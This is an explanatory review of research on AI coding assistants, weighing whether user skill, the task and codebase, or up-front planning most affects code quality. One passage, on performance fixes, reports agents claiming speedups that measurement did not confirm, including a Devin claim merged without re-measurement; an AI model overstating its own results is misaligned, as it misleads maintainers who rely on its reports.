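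Before starting, students answered 12 multiple-choice questions about HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages that control a web page's structure, appearance and behaviour. Afterwards, a language model marked each game against 15 rules, with five about taking turns and placing symbols, five about the end of the game, three about the status message and two about centring the page. Two researchers marked 20 of the games by hand. They agreed with each other on 98% of the rules, and the model agreed almost perfectly with one of the researchers.

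Agent users finished faster and built more accurate games. Among chatbot users, higher quiz scores went with more accurate games, but quiz scores did not predict accuracy among agent users, because all their games scored highly. If the chatbot group stands in for people without AI in the regression formula, b2 is positive and b2 + b3 can't be distinguished from zero. Complete levelling would produce this pattern, at least for this game and this measure.

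The marking scheme may have exaggerated the contrast. A game that could not detect a win failed six of the 15 rules, including those about ties and displaying the result. A chatbot user who ran out of time before writing that part could therefore lose 40% of the marks for one omission. This would spread out the chatbot group's scores and make differences in skill easier to detect in that group.

### Why the two studies disagree

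The studies differed in more than their results, and several of the differences could have affected how much skill mattered.

| | Thorgeirsson and colleagues | Balepur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students using an agent | 100 | 27 |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
| Requirements | Students described a sample application | Students received a full list |
| Code | Hidden | Visible and editable |
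| Test of skill | General programming concepts | HTML, CSS and JavaScript |
| Scores with the agent | Average 45%, highest 83% | High for everyone |

A ceiling effect is the best-supported explanation, since all the American agent users scored highly, while the Zurich scores left plenty of room for differences in skill to show. The ceiling is partly a fault in the measurement, but a beginner's game that follows all 15 rules is as correct as an expert's by that standard, and many small programs people want are no harder than this one. The result can't show whether the same would happen with a harder program, or whether the experts' code was better in ways the rules didn't cover.

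The list of requirements may explain why the scores were so high. Balepur's students simply copied the requirements in 79% of their prompts to the agent, and 25 of the 27 agent users did this at least once. Because the researchers had derived their marking rules from the same list, a student could pass on most of what the marker would look for without fully understanding it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues withheld a written specification because they expected students to copy it into the agent. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from comparing two studies that also differed in many other ways. A direct test would have two groups build the same application with the same agent, and give only one group the list.

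The small sample may also have contributed. By the standard formula, a study of 27 people has only about an even chance of detecting a true correlation of .39, while a study of 100 has about a 98% chance. The American result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect of skill. But skill did predict accuracy in the chatbot group, which was just as small, so the experiment was large enough to find a strong effect. The agent must at least have reduced the effect of skill below what a group of 27 could show.

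We can only guess whether the choice of model affected the results. A stronger model might do more to reduce the differences between users, but that would explain these results only if GPT-4.1 were the stronger one. Thorgeirsson and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 because it did better on their tasks than the other models they tried, so an unusually weak model probably doesn't explain the gap between their students. Both models date from spring 2025, and much better ones have since replaced them. A newer agent would probably make fewer mistakes in both studies and might narrow the gap in Zurich, but it would still have no information about a feature of the sample application that the student had failed to mention.

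Hiding the code should have reduced the effect of skill, because good programmers couldn't use their knowledge to inspect or correct it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues therefore regard their estimate as a lower bound on the effect of computer science knowledge in AI-assisted programming generally. So the visibility of the code can't easily explain why they found a link between skill and scores while Balepur and colleagues, whose students could edit the code, did not.

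The difference between the skill tests is a more promising explanation, though nobody has tested it. Much of the American quiz covered details of web languages, such as which line of CSS centres a box, and an agent supplies these details. The Zurich test had more questions about how programs behave, which a user may still need to understand to describe a program. Giving both tests to the same agent users would show whether one kind of programming knowledge stays useful longer than the other.

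Neither study provides much evidence about domain expertise. Most students already understand meal plans, university courses and noughts and crosses, so they could differ in programming knowledge but understand the problem about equally well.

### What skill contributes through the prompt

If users can't see the code, they can influence it only through what they ask for and how they respond to the result. Thorgeirsson and colleagues asked an expert to grade each student's prompts for coherence, clarity and a suitable level of complexity. The expert did not know the students' essay marks or application scores. Students who wrote better essays also tended to write better prompts (a correlation of .35), and students who wrote better prompts tended to produce better applications (.48). In a statistical model, prompt quality accounted for about half of the relationship between essay marks and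 application scores.

This fits the idea that good writers succeed because they give clearer instructions, but poor results could also have lowered the prompt grades. The expert graded all of a student's prompts for a task together, including those written after something had gone wrong, and a student whose application keeps failing may start to write hurried and confused prompts. It is also unclear from the grades whether good prompts contained more information or only expressed it better.

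*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, tried to separate the effect of a prompt's information from the effect of its wording. It analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. The students wrote the prompts in early 2023 for a model that was then among the best. For each problem, they saw a few example inputs with their correct outputs, but the model did not. The students had to explain in words what the function should do, and could revise the prompt if the code failed the tests.

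In one problem, the function had to calculate a grocery bill including sales tax. A student described the multiplication and addition correctly, but the code failed because its answers had too many decimal places. The code passed after the student added an instruction to shorten the result to two decimal places. The original prompt had failed because it omitted this requirement, not because it was badly worded. The examples showed the requirement, and the student may have thought it too obvious to mention.

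Lucchetti and colleagues called each such piece of information a clue, and teachers with experience of introductory courses marked which clues each prompt contained. A student's last prompt for a problem succeeded 86% of the time when it had all the clues and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Some incomplete prompts succeeded only because they listed the expected answers to the tests, or because the function's name revealed the missing information.

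To test the effect of wording, the researchers replaced technical terms in the prompts with other words that students used, then generated code from both versions with newer models. Replacing a student's loose expression with the standard term did not reliably improve the code. Some replacements in the other direction made it worse, mostly where they changed the meaning. For example, replacing "list" with "set" specifies a different kind of data, and replacing "return" with "print" specifies a function that displays its answer but does not pass it to the rest of the program.

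The students often failed to see what their prompts were missing. Some revised a prompt, got the same wrong behaviour and revised it again. They eventually solved the problem in 30% of these cases, compared with 72% when they did not return to an earlier failure. Three quarters of the edits in these cycles only reworded or adjusted what the prompt already said. Most students who got out of a cycle did so by adding a new clue or more detail.

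The evidence on wording is stronger than the evidence on information because the researchers changed the wording and measured the effect. They did not test information in the same way, by adding missing clues to failed prompts. They also chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts tended to contain, so some relationship between clues and success is unsurprising. Still, the grocery bill and similar cases suggest how one missing fact could ruin an otherwise good prompt.

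Later work found exceptions to the rule that more information is better. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) compared benchmark prompts with less fully specified versions of them. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the changes fixed about four solutions for every ten they broke. On LiveCodeBench, which contains harder competition problems, they fixed almost as many as they broke. Variation in a model's answers could partly explain that near-even result, but 69 of the LiveCodeBench tasks improved consistently across several models, apparently because some details in the original descriptions had hindered the models. These results do not show that requirements can safely be left out, since a long problem statement can contain many details that are not requirements.

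The wording of a prompt can also matter. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite a study in which grammatical errors and changes of sentence structure made models noticeably worse at coding tasks. They also cite an experiment in which people described data transformations in words, both to a language model and to another person. Those with a programming background did slightly better, but how people communicated, such as whether they gave plenty of examples, mattered more. Some of what looks like programming skill in a prompt may therefore be a more general ability to explain a procedure.

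Beginners and more advanced students also prompt agents differently. Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, watched 19 students build a web application in Replit, a platform centred on an agent and a live preview. Ten were taking an advanced software engineering course and nine an introductory one. The advanced students were much more likely to include relevant details about the application's features or existing code in their prompts. Both groups spent most of their interactions testing and debugging, and they rarely looked at the code. The study was small and examined how students worked, so it does not show how much the difference in prompting improved the result.

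Users who don't know what information to add can also get stuck when debugging. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an analysis of livestreamed vibe coding in which one user pasted 31 error messages in a row into the assistant. Modern agents can often repair a fault from an error message. But error messages don't describe what the user wanted the program to do, so pasting in more of them may not help if the agent has misunderstood the request.

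### Correct code that its owner doesn't understand

Skill mattered more in the next part of Balepur's experiment. After submitting their games, the students answered 12 questions without access to their files. A language model had adapted the questions to each student's code. Agent users did worse on three of the four types of question.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users |
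|---|---|---|
| Which names and labels appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Chatbot users recognised far more snippets of their code because they had typed much of it themselves. Agent users barely recognised theirs, scoring close to the 50% that guessing would have given. The gap in explaining what a part was for is more important, because someone may need to know this to repair or extend the program. But agent users were just as good at predicting the effects of a change, so they still had some understanding of how the game worked.

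In both groups, students who did better on the initial quiz understood their code better. A beginner with an agent could therefore produce a game as correct as an expert's but understand its code less well. The 15 rules measured only the game, not the student's understanding of the code.

The students then had 20 minutes to extend their own game. They had to colour the symbols, add a reset button and let players win by taking all four corners. Only 16% of them had expected this kind of task. This time everyone used the restricted chatbot, and the researchers marked the results against 12 rules. Overall, the former agent users did about as well as the others.

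Balepur and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. They estimate that starting with better code raised agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, while weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant but not the level of understanding, so these estimates depend on assumptions about what else may have differed. But they could reasonably explain why a better starting point did not produce a clearly better final game.

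The evidence on skill in the extension task is less clear. Among students who had used the chatbot throughout, those with higher quiz scores extended their games more successfully, but quiz scores had no clear effect among former agent users. A simpler analysis, which assumed that skill had the same effect in both groups, found that it helped, mainly because skilled students understood their code better. The experiment had 27 people in each group, too few to tell which analysis is right.

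How students used the agent may also have mattered. Those who copied requirements into it averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. Those who translated requirements into technical terms, for example by asking for the status message to go in a paragraph below the heading, averaged 74%. Almost everyone copied at least once, so the groups overlap and the comparison is rough. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, so asking for explanations did not clearly help.

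Comprehension also varied with how students accepted changes. If a student sent a new prompt without reviewing the agent's last edits, the system accepted those edits automatically. The six students who let this happen averaged 62% on comprehension, compared with 78% for the seven who accepted edits file by file. Those seven had also done better on the initial quiz (71% against 60%), so part of the gap reflects what they already knew. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for quiz results, but they describe these analyses as exploratory. Students who care about the code may both review it and remember it, in which case forcing others to click through each file might achieve little.

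*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found a smaller difference with a chatbot. Its 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, each wrote one short piece of code with the chatbot and one without it. The researchers then planted faults in both pieces and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more faults in the code they had written themselves and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task had significantly lower comprehension.

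Users may not notice faults in their own code. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who practised vibe coding and found that non-coders, novices and professional developers described the quality of their code in broadly similar ways, but differed in how they checked it. Such opinions, like acceptance rates, are weak evidence of quality when users differ in their ability to spot faults. Thorgeirsson and colleagues avoided this problem by having someone else grade the applications, and found that students who knew more did better.

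## The view that the task and the codebase matter more than the user

Some researchers think that the task and its codebase explain more of the variation in code quality than the user does, because quality can vary even when the user stays the same. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant for a small web page that lists her company's holidays, and the page works at once. Later that day she asks the same assistant to change how an old payroll system handles unpaid leave. The new code passes the tests but breaks a report that another department relies on. Her skill hasn't changed between the two requests, so the difference must come from the work or from chance.

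A proper test of whether the task matters more than the user would have many people do the same large set of tasks. If average scores ranged from 40 to 90 across tasks but only from 60 to 70 across people, the task would matter more. The result would also depend on which people and tasks the researchers included, since complete beginners would widen the range across people and trivial tasks would widen the range across tasks. Most studies vary only the tasks or only the users, so they can show that the one they vary matters, but not that it matters more than the other.

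### What makes a task hard for an assistant

A larger task gives an assistant more chances to go wrong. If it got each step right 98% of the time and never noticed its mistakes, it would finish 5 steps without an error about 90% of the time, but 20 steps only about 67% of the time. Agents catch some mistakes by running the code, so quality may fall more slowly than this. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) reports that maintainers rejected some kinds of performance improvement by agents more often than others, but suggests that the size of the change may explain this better than the kind.

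The assistant also needs a description of what the program should do. In the student experiments, weaker programmers may have done well because they had a full list of requirements. Real work often starts without such a list, and writing one takes effort. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 people at a technology company, 13 of whom saw little or no gain from AI. One reason they gave was that a sufficiently detailed prompt was no easier to write than the code.

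New code has little to break in a new project, but in an old one other programs may depend on details that look like mistakes, so the assistant has to preserve existing behaviour as well as add to it. Established projects also have unwritten conventions, such as where a certain kind of function belongs. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers judged by hand whether agents' work on real open-source tasks was ready to merge. The agents often got the main functionality right but fell short on tests, formatting or general code quality. That fits the idea that meeting a project's standards is a separate difficulty from making the code work, although projects do write some of those standards down. METR used only 18 tasks from two projects and warns against taking the exact numbers seriously.

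Some results are easier to check than others. Anyone can see that a button is missing, but a passing test doesn't show that a change has made a program faster. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that measuring speed reliably takes repeated runs under controlled conditions. A user or an agent is more likely to correct a fault that shows up at once.

These features often occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Old projects are usually larger and have more unwritten rules, but they may also have more tests, which make checking easier. The effects also depend partly on the user. The task determines how much the assistant needs to know, but a user who knows the project's unwritten rules can tell the assistant about them.

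### METR's 2025 trial on familiar projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested AI on work that combined several of these difficulties. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged about ten years of age and more than a million lines of code. The trial ran from February to June 2025, so it now mainly shows what earlier tools could do.

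The developers listed real work that their projects needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split any task likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task, so the trial compared each developer's work with and without access to AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

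The work had to meet the project's usual standard. Another developer typically reviewed each pull request, and the participant made any changes the reviewer wanted before merging it. Poor AI suggestions would therefore mostly have slowed developers down, because they had to fix or discard those suggestions before merging.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in the quality of the pull requests. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes when they could use AI and 9 minutes when they couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody graded the code blind, so these results are only weak evidence that quality stayed the same.

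Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' optimism, which may have led them to keep using AI when it was slowing them down. Another was the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing the work himself.

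The other three explanations concerned the tasks and projects. Developers lost more time on tasks they already knew how to do. They also said that AI performed badly in large, complex codebases, and one felt that it had introduced as many errors as it fixed during a big reorganization of the code. The last explanation was that the model lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. One developer described a line that had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case, and the model had no access to that information.

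The evidence for these causes is much weaker than the evidence for the slowdown. The trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably, and Becker and colleagues call their analysis of the causes speculative. All the projects were large and mature, so the researchers couldn't test whether AI would have done better in small or new ones. They inferred that it would, partly from the developers' comments and partly from other experiments in which people worked on simpler projects and finished faster with AI.

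Familiarity also depends on both the person and the task. One developer thought that a job involving Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes, would have taken him three more hours without AI because he had never used them before. An expert in Git hooks would have saved less time, even with identical code from the AI. The pattern therefore doesn't show that AI writes worse code for familiar tasks, and it fits the levelling view as well as the view that the task matters most.

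### Why METR distrusts its newer figures

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
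| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI. METR calls the second result "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both newer intervals include zero, so neither result alone is clear evidence of a saving.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. By late 2025, some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

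In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on each of six tasks and five hours on each of the other four, for a total of 23 of 100 hours, or 23%. If he submits only the first six, the saving is 3 of 60 hours, or 5%. The coin flip still gives a fair estimate for the tasks he submitted, but they no longer represent all his work.

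METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those. Others ran agents in the background while they did something else, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of the finished work, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI, so the study may have compared times for work of unequal quality.

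The new developers had a smaller estimated time saving than the returning ones, even though their projects included smaller and newer ones. This is only weak evidence against the view that large, mature projects were the main cause of the original slowdown, because the intervals overlap widely and the two groups may have withheld different tasks.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) divided METR's tasks by how much time developers had predicted, before the coin flip, that AI would save. TFD estimated a speedup of 12% for tasks on which the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% for the rest. This suggests that developers had some idea of where AI would help, and that it may have been likely to help a lot on the tasks they withheld.

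TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimenting, because higher cutoffs seemed to produce larger differences, and did not estimate the uncertainty. AI can save an hour only on fairly long tasks, so the comparison may partly reflect task length. TFD also estimated the effect for each developer and found an average speedup of 7% and a maximum of 25%. Comparing this spread with the gap between the two groups of tasks would be unfair, though the spread looks larger, because it would set the most extreme of many individuals against the averages of two broad groups.

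Selection can also make AI look better than it is. In ordinary work, people tend to give an assistant the tasks they expect it to do well. A study of those tasks would overestimate how well the assistant would do on the work people keep for themselves. Anthropic's success rates, for example, cover only tasks that someone chose to bring to Claude Code.

### Experiments that varied the task

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the tasks themselves. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Rocks Coding, Not Development*, recruited 109 students in Beijing, mostly postgraduates, who had at least a year of professional experience. They randomly assigned each student to one of two kinds of work, and to do it with or without ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Students either solved two coding puzzles with complete instructions or fixed two real bugs in a small program that collected and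 displayed WeChat users' profile pictures. All the students could search the internet, and automatic tests scored their results out of 100.

| Task | Average score with ChatGPT | Average score without | Average time with ChatGPT | Average time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding puzzles | 86 | 78 | 37 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Bug fixes | 74 | 71 | 34 minutes | 36 minutes |

Only the difference in time on the puzzles was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT helped with simple coding but not much with typical development. Their speed results suggest this, but their quality results don't establish it, because they found no significant improvement in quality on either task. They also didn't test whether the benefit differed between the two tasks, a weakness shared by the GitHub comparison of junior and senior developers.

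The screen recordings show that users still mattered within a single task. Of the 25 students who had ChatGPT for the bug fixes, 8 pasted in the instructions and code and tried to leave everything to it. They often gave up or submitted poor work. Another 12 used it to understand the program and discuss possible solutions. The remaining 5, often good developers, read the code themselves, asked only a few specific questions and tended to finish fast. Wang and colleagues did not assign these approaches, so the students' ability may explain the results just as well as how they used ChatGPT.

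A field study at the software company SAP covered more kinds of work. Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2025), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, gave 22 professional developers tasks in six categories: coding, debugging, documentation, writing tests, summarizing and brainstorming. In the first session half of them worked without Copilot, and in the second everyone had it. Those with Copilot could accept its suggestions in the code, use its chat, do both or ignore it.

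Developers completed debugging, testing and summary tasks significantly less often than coding tasks. They were more likely to complete a task when they used only chat than when they worked without Copilot, while suggestions in the code made no significant difference. They worked faster when they used either one alone than when they used neither, but saved no significant time when they used both. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that people switched methods when the first wasn't working, in which case using both was partly a sign that the task was already going badly.

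The study can't show whether Copilot helped more with some categories of task than with others. That would require an AI × task term, like the AI × skill term in the earlier regression formula, but Brandebusemeyer and colleagues estimated the effects of each category and each way of using Copilot separately. Their result means that debugging was harder to complete than coding, which may be equally true without AI. The tasks also came from a benchmark and took under six minutes on average without Copilot, so they involved few of the difficulties of an old codebase.

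### Agents' pull requests by type of work

Public pull requests cover far more real work than any experiment. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined 7,156 of them from five agents, nearly all from the first seven months of 2025. They kept only closed requests that someone other than the creator had commented on or reviewed. The share that maintainers accepted varied considerably with the type of work.

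| Type of work | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Routine chores | 84% |
| Documentation | 82% |
| Reorganizing code | 71% |
| New features | 66% |
| Bug fixes | 66% |
| Tests | 62% |
| Performance improvements | 55% |

Pinna and colleagues call the type of task a dominant factor in acceptance, but in their data the choice of agent could matter just as much. Maintainers accepted 83% of the bug fixes from OpenAI's Codex but only 46% of those from Devin, a wider gap than the difference in acceptance rates between chores and performance improvements. The researchers had no information about the skill of the people who directed the agents, so they couldn't determine whether the task mattered more than the user.

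Other studies of agents' pull requests find similar differences between types of task, though not in all projects. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also reports higher acceptance for documentation and maintenance than for features and bug fixes, although Codex's acceptance rate was above 80% for both features and fixes. In *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS Development* (2026), the type of work made a clear difference to acceptance in Android projects but hardly any in iOS projects. Bug fixes had one of the highest acceptance rates on Android, at 75%, but a relatively low one in the broader collection. A ranking of tasks from one set of projects may therefore not hold in another.

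Acceptance is also an unreliable measure of quality. Maintainers may review documentation less strictly than code, as Pinna and colleagues acknowledge, and a mistake in a help page usually does less harm than one in a payment function. The problem is clearer with performance improvements, because researchers can measure whether the program got faster.

Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in 582 projects. Of the pull requests that had been closed, maintainers had merged 57%, and they gave no reason for 61% of the rejections. The share of other agent pull requests that a project had merged predicted the decision better than almost anything about the fix itself. As that share rose, acceptance of the performance fixes rose from 33% to 84%. Merged fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they changed than rejected fixes did, but the researchers detected no difference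 between the two groups in the type of problem, the tests or the measurements.

This is good evidence that the project affects whether maintainers accept an agent's work, but much weaker evidence that it affects how good the work is. Some projects may attract more skilled agent users or suit agents better, while others may have maintainers who distrust agents.

Qi and colleagues then ran some of the fixes. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 improved performance as much as the agent had claimed, 3 improved it by less, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed what the program did with inputs that the tests didn't cover. Of 23 rejected fixes, only 6 delivered the claimed improvement. Maintainers may have had some success telling good fixes from bad, but the researchers chose the two groups by different rules, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

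In one case from the scheduling service Cal.com, Devin reported that it had cut a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the new speed test, a colleague approved the change, and they merged it about an hour after Devin had submitted it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. The claim may well have been true, but the decision to merge the change adds little evidence for it.

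### How much a single task can show

Some of the most favourable results for AI come from experiments with one small, clearly defined task. In *Does GitHub Copilot improve code quality?*, GitHub reports a randomised trial of its own product. It recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience, and 202 submitted valid work, 104 with Copilot and 98 without AI. They all wrote part of a web server for fictional restaurant reviews. The average submission was about 85 lines long.

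Developers with Copilot were 53% more likely to pass all ten tests. This is a relative figure, so if 40% of those without Copilot had passed, about 61% of those with it would have. Other developers then reviewed the code without knowing which group had written it. They found slightly fewer readability problems in the Copilot code, one every 18 lines rather than every 16, and were 5% more likely to approve it. They also rated it higher for readability, reliability, maintainability and concision, by 1% to 3% according to GitHub's text and by about 2.5% to 4% according to its table.

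Random assignment and blind review make GitHub's study better evidence on quality than most company research. Still, GitHub sells Copilot and chose the task, and it is not entirely clear how many submissions the reviewers saw. GitHub reports 1,293 reviews in total and at least ten per submission, which would cover at most 129 of the 202 submissions. The maintainability ratings are also opinions about a short program that nobody had to change later.

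Peng and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), gave 95 freelance programmers the same task so that they could measure performance precisely. But that precision applies only to the task tested. With 2,000 participants instead of 202, GitHub would have estimated Copilot's effect on a restaurant review server more precisely but still learned nothing about its effect on payroll systems. Becker and colleagues add that the small web server in Peng's experiment probably resembles much of the code that models learn from, and that the programmers could see the tests.

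In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic task, asking 96 Google engineers to do a complex piece of company work. They estimated that AI made the engineers about 21% faster, with a wide confidence interval. This counts against the idea that AI helps only with easy work. However, the study measured speed on only one task, and the researchers warn that the size of the effect may not apply to other tools or later versions.

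Even the experiments that compared kinds of work used few examples of each. Wang and colleagues represented typical development with two bugs in one small program, and each category in the SAP study contained only two tasks. An unusually awkward bug could make debugging in general look hard. METR's first trial had hundreds of varied tasks but only 16 developers. In its second, developers withheld work that suits AI best, which biased the choice of tasks. METR is now considering fixed tasks for future experiments, which would prevent this, but the results would then depend on which tasks it chose.

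## The view that planning decides the result

An old payroll system is hard for an assistant to work on partly because nobody has told the assistant which of the system's oddities matter. People who emphasize planning argue that the user can supply this information before the assistant writes any code. In their view, an agent guesses at whatever a request leaves out, and a wrong guess becomes harder to remove once other code depends on it. They therefore think the user should first decide what the program must do and write it down.

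One randomised experiment supports this view for small programs written with a chatbot. People who had to write a full specification got code that failed about half as many hidden tests. The evidence from real projects is much weaker. Nobody seems to have published a trial that assigns programmers using a current coding agent to plan or not to plan and compares their code.

### What practitioners do before they ask for code

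Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied what four well-known programmers wrote about their work with agents in 2025. All four decided the purpose, the constraints and the criteria for success before they handed any work to an agent. They might let an agent draft a specification or suggest alternatives, but they made the decisions themselves. Ververs and colleagues picked the four partly for their reputations, so the study describes how some successful people work but doesn't show that planning made them successful.

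*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* describes similar habits among 13 professionals. Two were only debugging, and the other 11 kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two corrected an agent's draft, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. Two people had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. In the accompanying survey of 99 developers, respondents said in 28 answers that agents were good at following a well-defined plan, and disagreed in only 2. In all seven answers that discussed vague or open-ended tasks, they said agents were unsuitable for them.

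A full version of the routine has six steps.

1. State the goal, and what the change should leave alone.
2. List the constraints, such as rules the program must obey and existing behaviour it must keep.
3. Work through the edge cases.
4. Have the agent propose a plan, and correct the plan before approving it.
5. Let the agent write the code, preferably a few steps at a time.
6. Compare the result with the plan.

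A misunderstanding is easiest to catch at the fourth step, because a user can reject one line of a plan in seconds but may need an hour to find the same mistake in finished code. Many agents now have a plan mode for this purpose. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code in this mode reads the project but normally can't edit its source until the user approves a plan. The handbook recommends plan mode for work with several stages, unclear requirements or effects on many files. It says a plan should "reduce uncertainty before edits, not restate your request in longer form," and is ready for approval when it lists every file that will change, the decisions a person still has to make, the tests and a way to undo the work.

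### One request at three levels of detail

Suppose a user wants a function that suggests meeting times. She could write a one-line request, a list of requirements or a full specification.

| What the user writes | What the agent still has to guess |
|---|---|
| **One line:** "Suggest free times for a meeting on a given day." | What information the function receives, what it returns, whether to keep to working hours, and what to do if nothing is free |
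| **List of requirements:** Take the day's events and the length of the meeting. Return possible start times within working hours that don't clash with an event. Return an empty list if there are none. | When working hours begin and end, whether the meeting must also finish within them, how far apart the suggestions should be, and whether a meeting may start the moment another ends |
| **Full specification:** All of the above, plus: working hours are 09:00 to 17:00, and the meeting must end by 17:00. Offer start times every 15 minutes, earliest first. Back-to-back meetings are allowed. Events may overlap. Reject a length of zero or less. Never change the calendar. | How to organize the code, and anything the user didn't think of, such as lunch breaks or colleagues in another time zone |

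With only the list, an agent might offer 16:45 for a one-hour meeting, because the start time is within working hours. The user probably wouldn't notice if she tried the function on a quiet morning. The full specification rules this out, but it can also contain mistakes. If it says the working day ends at 17:00 but her office closes at 18:00, the agent will follow the written rule and leave out an hour of good suggestions.

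The example also suggests why people object to planning. The full specification may take longer to write than the function, and a good model would guess many of these details correctly. Whether planning is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the model guesses wrong and how serious the mistakes are. If a specification takes 20 minutes and prevents a mistake that would take two hours to find and repair, it saves time on average only when the chance of that mistake is above one in six.

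### The closest thing to a trial

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested how much detail people need to write down. They recruited 72 people who had taken a course in requirements engineering, the discipline of working out and recording what software must do. Each participant wrote a small Python function with the free version of ChatGPT-4o. Half wrote a function that suggests meeting times, much like the one above, and the other half wrote one that decides whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests.

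Everyone with the same task received the same description, roughly as detailed as the list of requirements in the table. Onagh and Nayebi randomly assigned 24 people to each of three conditions. The first group could start prompting immediately. The second first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria (conditions the result has to meet), constraints and assumptions. The third filled in a longer template that also covered invariants (properties that must always hold), things the program must never do, edge cases and rules for choosing between equally valid answers. The researchers ran every submission against 33 hidden tests.

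| What participants wrote first | Average number of failed tests | Share of invariant tests failed | Predicted score minus actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.5 | 93% | +23 points |
| Short template | 19.7 | 85% | +6 points |
| Full template | 11.4 | 31% | −22 points |

The full template cut failures by 47%, compared with 9% for the short one. Even so, only one of the 72 submissions passed every test. In a simple comparison, the difference between the three groups was clearly significant. A further analysis that adjusted for the task and the uneven spread of failures estimated that the full template cut failures by 52%, with a confidence interval of 7% to 76%. That result was no longer significant after Onagh and Nayebi corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The experiment is therefore good evidence that detailed specifications helped, but weaker evidence of how much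 they helped.

The choice of tests probably made the benefit look larger than it would be in ordinary work. Onagh and Nayebi based some tests on plausible rules that the task description had left out, and sorted all the tests into categories such as invariants, edge cases and choices between valid answers. The full template had questions on the same categories. A good template should prompt people to consider likely faults, but nobody on a real project can match the template to the faults in advance.

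It is also unclear how the template helped. Participants may have given the model better information, or understood the problem better after thinking it through. Onagh and Nayebi accept that they measured both effects together. On average, people with the full template mentioned only 60% of its contents in their prompts. Among everyone who filled in a template, those who reused more of it had fewer failures (14.1 against 19.5). However, the difference wasn't significant after adjustment, and participants chose how much to reuse.

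Onagh and Nayebi also tried to identify which parts of a specification were most useful. Functional requirements, invariants and prohibited behaviours were associated with higher scores, and acceptance criteria with lower ones. They suggest that acceptance criteria appeared more often in harder specifications. A simpler explanation is that, as printed, only the short template asked for acceptance criteria, and only the full one asked for the three elements associated with higher scores. These associations may therefore largely reflect the difference between the groups.

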